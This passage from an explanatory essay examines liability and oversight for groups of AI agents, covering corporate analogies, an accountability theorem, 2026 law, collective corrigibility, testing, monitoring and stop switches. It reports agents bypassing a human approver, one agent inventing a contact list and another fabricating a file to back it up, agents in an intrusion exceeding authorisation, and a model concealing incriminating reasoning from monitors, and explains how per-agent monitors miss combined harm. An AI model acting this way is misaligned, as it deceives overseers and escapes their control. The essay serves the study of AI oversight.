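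In his interview with Franklin and Rachman, Christian List points out that companies raised the same difficulty long before AI did. A company can cause harm for which no employee, manager or board member is individually liable. The law then holds the company itself liable, and some jurisdictions also let prosecutors charge it with crimes. List asks whether people should treat harm from an AI system like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to close this gap in responsibility.

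He also asks how anyone could punish an AI group. A court can take a company's assets, but a group of agents normally has none. A law could require each group to hold money or insurance before it starts work, which would at least compensate victims. Deterrence is harder. Managers try to avoid fines because their company will still exist next year and has something to lose. The company's three agents stop when the job ends, so shutting them down takes away nothing they would have kept, and anyone can start identical copies the next day. A penalty would probably have to reach the people who train the model, choose it or write its instructions. Ordinary corporate liability already covers many of them.

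The comparison with companies also assumes an organised group. In a dispute Fourie recounts, Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's chain of command and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into decisions of the company, and Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. The agents on the OpenAI message board, whose coordinators kept changing, had much less structure than a company, so French's argument is harder to apply to them. If Velasquez is right, we have to look for someone to hold responsible among the group's members, and then among the people who run them.

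The law can assign liability without first settling this dispute. Fourie separates legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by acting, from moral agency, which involves intentions and motives. A company can owe money without having a conscience, and a group of agents could in principle do the same. In the interview, Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal status for companies run by AI. Such a status could let owners keep the profits while victims go unpaid, if the group itself is liable but holds little money.

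### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had little practice handling.

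An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had not been watching the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly.

A company could easily build a crumple zone into a group of agents. Suppose the company requires an employee to approve deletions, and the coder sends her a list of 40 volumes identified only by number. She has a minute to decide, and she approves the list. The record then shows that a human authorised the loss. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had the information, time and authority to refuse.

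### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that in some systems no acceptable way of sharing out responsibility exists. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome among the people and AI agents in a system, subject to four conditions:

- Nobody gets a share unless their actions affected the outcome.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
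- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another, as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic program and the program adjusts its next advice. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and *m* the number of members in the smallest loop.

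Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. The shares can then add up to at most *m*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/*m*.

Above this threshold, the "accountability horizon", no division of responsibility meets all the conditions. For a loop of three agents, the threshold is about 0.667. In the example of a trading firm, *a* is 0.621, so the shares can add up to as much as 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If *a* rises to 0.70, the limit falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and review boards cannot change this unless they reduce the agents' autonomy.

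The proof assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would approve and what it decides for itself, that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed, and that reactions around a loop die down. Real groups can break the last two assumptions. The agents in July kept opening new channels, and the rival programmers in Anthropic's experiment often escalated their conflict instead of settling it. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks whether the mathematics is consistent, not whether it fits deployed systems. Their three original examples, a hospital, the trading firm and a government office, all fall outside the impossible zone.

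The conditions are also open to challenge. Someone who loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger can foresee a one-in-six chance of death, but few people would call them one-sixth responsible. An independent agent can also be predictable. If coders delete unlabelled backups in most runs, a manager can expect it to happen again without knowing how they reason.

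Perhaps the most serious problem is that the proof treats everyone outside the loop as having no effect on its outcome. This excludes the company that chose to set up the loop, which most people would consider first when asking who is responsible. A division of responsibility that meets all four conditions may also assign most of it to AI agents, which cannot pay compensation. The theorem is a useful warning that dividing responsibility according to foresight can leave some of it unassigned, but it doesn't show that courts will be unable to find anyone liable.

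### What the law says in late 2026

Much of the law that applies to agents predates them, and under it responsibility falls mostly on the people and companies around them. This is clearest for *deployers*, the organisations that put a system to use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the server example, a customer who sued the company would probably not have to prove which of its three agents was at fault, because the company runs them all.

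Users can also be bound by what their agents do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Someone whose agent orders the wrong shoes may still owe the shop money.

Developers' liability is less settled. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so people can claim for harm from a defective program without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers the loss of personal data but not of data used for professional purposes, so a customer who lost family photographs might have a claim, but the company could not claim for its own lost records. In 2025 the EU withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

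In the United States, most liability claims rest on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

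Some scholars think existing principles are enough. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law can treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards such as reasonable care. This avoids the question of what an agent meant to do. The approach works less well when everyone took reasonable care and the group still did something new. Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for the most dangerous systems, along with compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

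Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard take their model from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves. They sort AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether anyone can answer for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot, whose owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed, which the law largely tolerates |
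| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients, which needs closer regulation and has a liable owner | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents without human oversight |

Farrar presents the July intrusion as a version of the wolf. But OpenAI clearly owned those agents, so they were closer to a pit bull that had got off its leash. The scheme is clearest for systems that stay in one category. It is less clear how long an owner should remain liable for a group that has escaped, especially if other people's agents have joined it.

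Tracing matters much more when the agents belong to different companies. If the planner came from one supplier and the coder from another, who pays could depend on whether blame falls on the agent that made the first error or the one that had the last chance to stop it. Even the best tracing software would name the wrong agent in about one case in five. Courts have an older way to protect the victim, *joint and several liability*, which Tibebu and Shemtaga also mention. Under this rule, each company can be liable for the whole of a loss that nobody can divide. The customer can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then argue over their shares, with the agents' logs as evidence.

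## Oversight of the whole group

Courts can decide who pays for lost backups, but they can't bring the data back. To prevent the loss, the company might check every agent and review every request before approving it. This can fail even if each check is accurate. Suppose there are two copies of the backups, and two coders each ask to delete a different one. Either deletion is harmless while the other copy exists, so an employee who considers the requests separately could reasonably approve both, leaving no backups.

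A similar problem affects *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown by authorised people. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that each defer to a person when working alone can stop deferring when they work together.

### Two advertising campaigns and one manager

The proof builds on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which one agent can act, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide. The agent wants what the person wants but is unsure how good the action will be. Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the person always decides correctly, because they block the action whenever it would lose points. But if the person decides wrongly more than 40 percent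 of the time, the agent expects to do better by acting immediately.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the agent's estimate of the action's value by a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and use *β* for how erratically the person chooses. They show that the agent is willing to wait whenever

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*.

So an agent defers while it is uncertain, and stops when it becomes confident or judges the person unreliable. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

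In the example with two agents, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. A marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so together they earn 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what each would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes chooses badly. The table gives the earnings agent 1 and agent 2 expect, in that order.

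| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting to launching, by 0.49 to 0.48. The same is true with the roles reversed, so a tester who examined either agent alone would find it corrigible. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch, by 0.41 to 0.39, because waiting would let the manager run only the second campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also prefers to launch, by 0.10 to 0.03. Both agents launching is the only combination in the table where neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

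Both agents want the firm to make money, and they bypass the manager only because they disagree about the facts.

### When deference carries over

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of the agents' actions together is simply the sum of their separate values, agents that defer when alone also defer in a group of any size. Otherwise, an agent's decision depends on how much its action adds to what the other agent is already doing. Suppose an agent expects its action alone to be worth 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5, so it waits. If the two actions together produce an extra 0.15, the agent expects to add 0.55 and acts without asking. The combined value is close to a simple sum when two agents switch off idle machines, but not when they delete two copies of the same backup.

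In the advertising example, 0.48 is only just below the limit. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values, and they regard the simple sum as the exception. Their model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and know each other's beliefs. Language-model agents usually can communicate, which might help them agree to wait but would also let them mislead one another. In an earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop include a case in which one agent defends against an adversary, and work out what the defender must believe about the game and the person's rationality to keep asking for supervision.

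A promise to wait could make a large difference. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Whether both wait or both act, neither system gains by switching alone. With these payoffs, a system does better to wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one third. This illustration suggests that agents might need little reassurance about one another.

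The agents in these models defer only when they expect to gain by it. If software prevents an agent from launching a campaign without the manager's approval, the agent's expectations no longer matter. The result is a reason to enforce important approvals rather than rely on each agent's willingness to ask.

### Testing the assembled group

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends testing the assembled system in a controlled environment. Testers would begin with a few agents and a few permitted actions, then add more as the results justify it. They would also introduce faults, such as a missing subagent, a corrupted file or two tools with conflicting outputs, and see whether the group contains the problem or makes it worse. The server company could include an unlabelled volume of dummy backups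 and check whether it survives.

Such a test can catch failures that appear only through interaction, but it requires many runs. If each agent can be in one of four states, three agents have 64 possible combinations and ten have more than a million. Testers also have to repeat each run, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Even after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Reid and colleagues add that the agents and their connections may change after release, and that simplified simulations differ greatly from real conditions.

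In the summer of 2026, system cards, the safety documents developers publish with new models, contained few tests of groups of agents. Anderson found on 26 August that the only ones were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Capability tests show whether agents can work together, but not whether a group keeps to limits that nobody wrote down.

In September, OpenAI described a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. As described, though, the test covers only what a single model does when it is stuck, so it doesn't measure how a model responds when others have already exceeded their authorisation.

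### Limits for every subagent

The company could send each subagent the original wording of its request, with every limit, instead of letting the planner paraphrase it. Some evidence suggests that early mistakes matter most. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

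Reid and colleagues also recommend replacing free text between agents with forms that have required fields. In their example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without a departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the form had required a departure city, the booking agent would have asked for it. A field for "data that must survive" would similarly protect the backups, but only a company that had already thought of the danger would include it.

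These measures have few drawbacks beyond longer messages and some loss of flexibility. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, since the consultancy experiments did not test whether giving every agent the full request would close the gap in ethics scores.

Some limits apply to a group's total, and giving every agent the same limit doesn't enforce them. If each of 20 subagents is allowed to delete up to 5 percent of a company's data, together they can delete all of it. Software has to keep one count for the whole group. Reid and colleagues recommend group-wide limits on the number of subagents, their requests to other services and the resources they use. They also recommend that each agent pass on less authority than it has, and that authority be checked again before every sensitive action.

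The plan summaries that nodes exchanged in partial global planning anticipated part of this, but those nodes already had a common goal.

### An arbiter with a clear question

Naming one agent as arbiter is not enough. An appointed chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game project, and a chairperson that could only summarise failed to break deadlocks in another experiment.

Anthropic used a narrower arbiter when its agents searched for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was genuine and new. An arbiter can check the answers to those questions, while a chief executive has to decide what would make a good game. Anthropic did not report a comparable search without the arbiter, so the arbiter's contribution is unknown.

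The clearest evidence that central control can help comes from Hearsay-II, whose error rate rose sharply when researchers removed the scheduler's priorities. But persuasive messages can sway a language model that does the scheduling, and its mistakes affect every agent that depends on it. People therefore need to see its reasons as well as its decisions, as BB1's users could, and be able to overrule it.

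### Records that people can use

A shared record can mislead agents. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village were organising an event. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. According to Reid and colleagues, the others took the file as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

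Reid and colleagues suggest labelling every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. This would have made the empty file easier to distinguish from a real list. They also recommend recording how each agent interpreted a message, because two agents may read the same words differently.

Most of the work of oversight is reading. At ten seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files from the July incident would take one person more than 190 hours to read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly by the fact that people check it much less often than it acts. Software can search and summarise the records, but it also makes mistakes, as the investigators of the July incident discovered.

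Reid and colleagues recommend that companies set a maximum workload for each reviewer, insert known errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewer catches. This would show whether reviewers still catch errors at the end of a busy day. Companies could automatically approve low-risk actions that people can easily reverse, leaving reviewers more time for riskier ones such as deletions.

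Monitors also need to read the agents' records together. According to Anderson, all the current monitoring methods he knows of examine each agent separately, so they can miss a harm whose parts look innocent. For example, a monitor that read each coder's record separately would miss that both copies of the backups were lost. The agents' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what its reasoning reveals, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

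### Identities and owners

If three copies of one model share an account, the log can't show which of them deleted a file. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a lasting identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for its configuration and behaviour. The technology for this already exists and fits into the systems companies use to manage employees' access.

An agent's identity helps investigators trace an action and helps staff withdraw that agent's permissions without stopping the rest. It doesn't guarantee that a message is true, as the signed messages in July showed. It also can't identify a culprit when every action was reasonable and only the combination did harm. Reid and colleagues think investigators can attribute such a failure only to the participating agents as a group.

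Giving each agent an owner can also reproduce the original problem among people. The planner's owner and the coder's owner may each assume that the other has checked the storage volumes. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole job. Smith's contract net had the same gap, because it had managers only for single contracts.

The evidence for naming a human owner is again indirect, because the coder whose responsibility for safety helped in the sepsis experiment was an AI agent. A human owner without the time, information and authority to refuse a request would be only a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

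### Stopping everything

Switching off an orchestrator may leave its subagents running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to every agent it has started, and that each agent also stop automatically after a fixed time. In July, though, many agents had joined without an assignment, and the group carried on after losing its main coordinators. A stop command therefore has to reach every agent directly, whatever chain of command the agents have set up.

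The halt signal in Brooks's robot was a command of this kind. The equivalent for a group of language-model agents is a switch in the software that runs them, which stops them whether or not they agree.

After the July incident, OpenAI began monitoring all its internal use of Astra with tools, with alerts to staff who can stop the work. TechSpot reports that the company also removed vulnerable shared services, and that a severe alert pauses the work unless somebody clears it within 30 minutes. By contrast, one of the July agents had taken about 40 seconds of silence as permission.

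Thirty minutes is still a long time for a large group, because a group that sends eight messages a second will send more than 14,000 if it keeps working while staff consider the alert. OpenAI also reports that the similar monitoring it now applies to customers' use of Astra with tools uses a significant amount of computing power. False alarms interrupt useful work, and an abrupt stop can leave a job half finished, so Reid and colleagues recommend saving earlier states that people can restore. A company can test its own switch by stopping a practice group without warning and counting the agents that are still running a minute later.

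### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Many of these measures depend on someone noticing a fault, so adding reviewers seems likely to help. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors are independent, only 0.1 percent of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the training of the model they all run on. That cause makes every reviewer miss the same 5 percent of faults. Among the other 95 percent, each reviewer misses about 5.3 percent independently, to make up the total of 10. The share that gets past *n* reviewers is

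0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ.

With three reviewers this is about 5 percent, or 50 times as much as with independent errors. Further reviewers of the same kind hardly help, but a different reviewer does, even a worse one:

| Reviewers | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Three that each miss 10%, with independent errors | 0.1% |
| Three that each miss 10%, half from a common cause | 5.0% |
| Ten of the same kind | 5.0% |
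| Two of the same kind, plus an unrelated reviewer that misses 20% | 1.1% |

Copies of one model share habits. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. The arithmetic supports this advice if the second family makes different mistakes.

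Models from different developers may still make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each picked at random from three wrong answers, they would agree only a third of the time. This suggests that models from different developers are far from independent. The agents in the AI Village, for example, came from several companies but believed in the same imaginary list. The 60 percent figure can't be used directly in the formula, though, because it is not the share of faults that two reviewers would both miss.

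Reviewers can also fail together for reasons outside the models. The reviews that failed to close the ethics gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments relied largely on existing tests and tickets. If the ticket omits a limit, reviewers from three model families can all approve work that breaks it. Giving one reviewer the original request, or having a program try to restore a backup, would help more. Such a program checks only a small part of the job, but a persuasive message from the coder can't affect its result.

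Extra reviewers also block more good work. If one rejection is enough to stop a change, and each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound changes, three independent reviewers will stop about 14 percent of them.

### Official guidance

In August 2026, the Gradient Institute published a report by Reid and colleagues, which it had prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report is mainly about groups of agents and treats failures of single agents as background. It is not binding, makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any action.

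It distinguishes three settings by who can enforce rules. If one organisation runs every agent, it can apply all of the measures above. If several organisations bring agents to a shared platform, each controls only its own agents and depends on the rules they have all agreed to. On the open internet, nobody can stop the whole group. A company can enter one of the last two settings without noticing, such as when a customer sends an AI agent to deal with its chatbot.

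Other official documents address groups less specifically or through general rules. According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, found that interactions between agents create further risks. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. A "system" could contain one agent or many, but the rule does not explain how to stop a group whose members belong to different companies. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to test agents together as well as individually.

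Companies face a related difficulty when they approve agents, because conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system will do, and nobody can write such a list for agents that plan their own work. Reid and colleagues report that many projects never get past the experimental stage for this reason. They suggest approving each plan instead of approving the agent once. For a group, that would help by putting both requests to delete the backups in front of the same person. They also suggest treating an agent like an apprentice and extending its responsibilities as evidence accumulates, although evidence about one agent may not hold once it works with different agents.

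### Better agents or better rules

OpenAI calls the alignment of its models "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Good evidence supports this emphasis. A newer model nearly closed the ethics gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, and Mythos 5 agents almost always reached a truce. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as its predecessor for more serious misaligned behaviour.

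Anthropic, by contrast, concludes that aligning individual agents does not ensure that they coordinate. It compares agents with people, who rely on courts, reputations and peer review to correct misplaced trust without anyone becoming a better judge of the truth. Agents have no such institutions yet. Reid and colleagues argue more directly that some failures can't be broken down into failures of individual members, so rules have to apply to the whole system.

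Both companies use more than one approach. OpenAI has added monitoring, stricter isolation and the ability to stop work, while Anthropic continues to train its models to behave better. Anthropic became less confident after the summer's incidents, and when it released Claude Fable 5.1 it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

The theorem about collective corrigibility supports rules for the group, because it shows that agents with good intentions can still bypass a person. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns agents that weigh up whether to defer. A developer could avoid the problem in the advertising example by changing only the individual agents, training each one never to override a person, whatever it expected to gain. That training would not save the backups when two coders each ask for permission and receive it. Each coder has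 deferred as it should, and the fault lies in an approval process that never compares their requests.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which failures will remain as models improve. Better models should become less likely to sabotage rivals or join an intrusion, and a very capable coder might ask whether another copy of the backup exists. But even that coder cannot take account of a limit that nobody gave it and it has no way to discover. A newer model did not narrow the gap in the news recommender, which suggests that better models may not fix every failure.

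The two approaches also depend on different people. Only developers can retrain a model, and the server company may wait months for a better one, but the company can lock the last copy of its backups itself the same afternoon.
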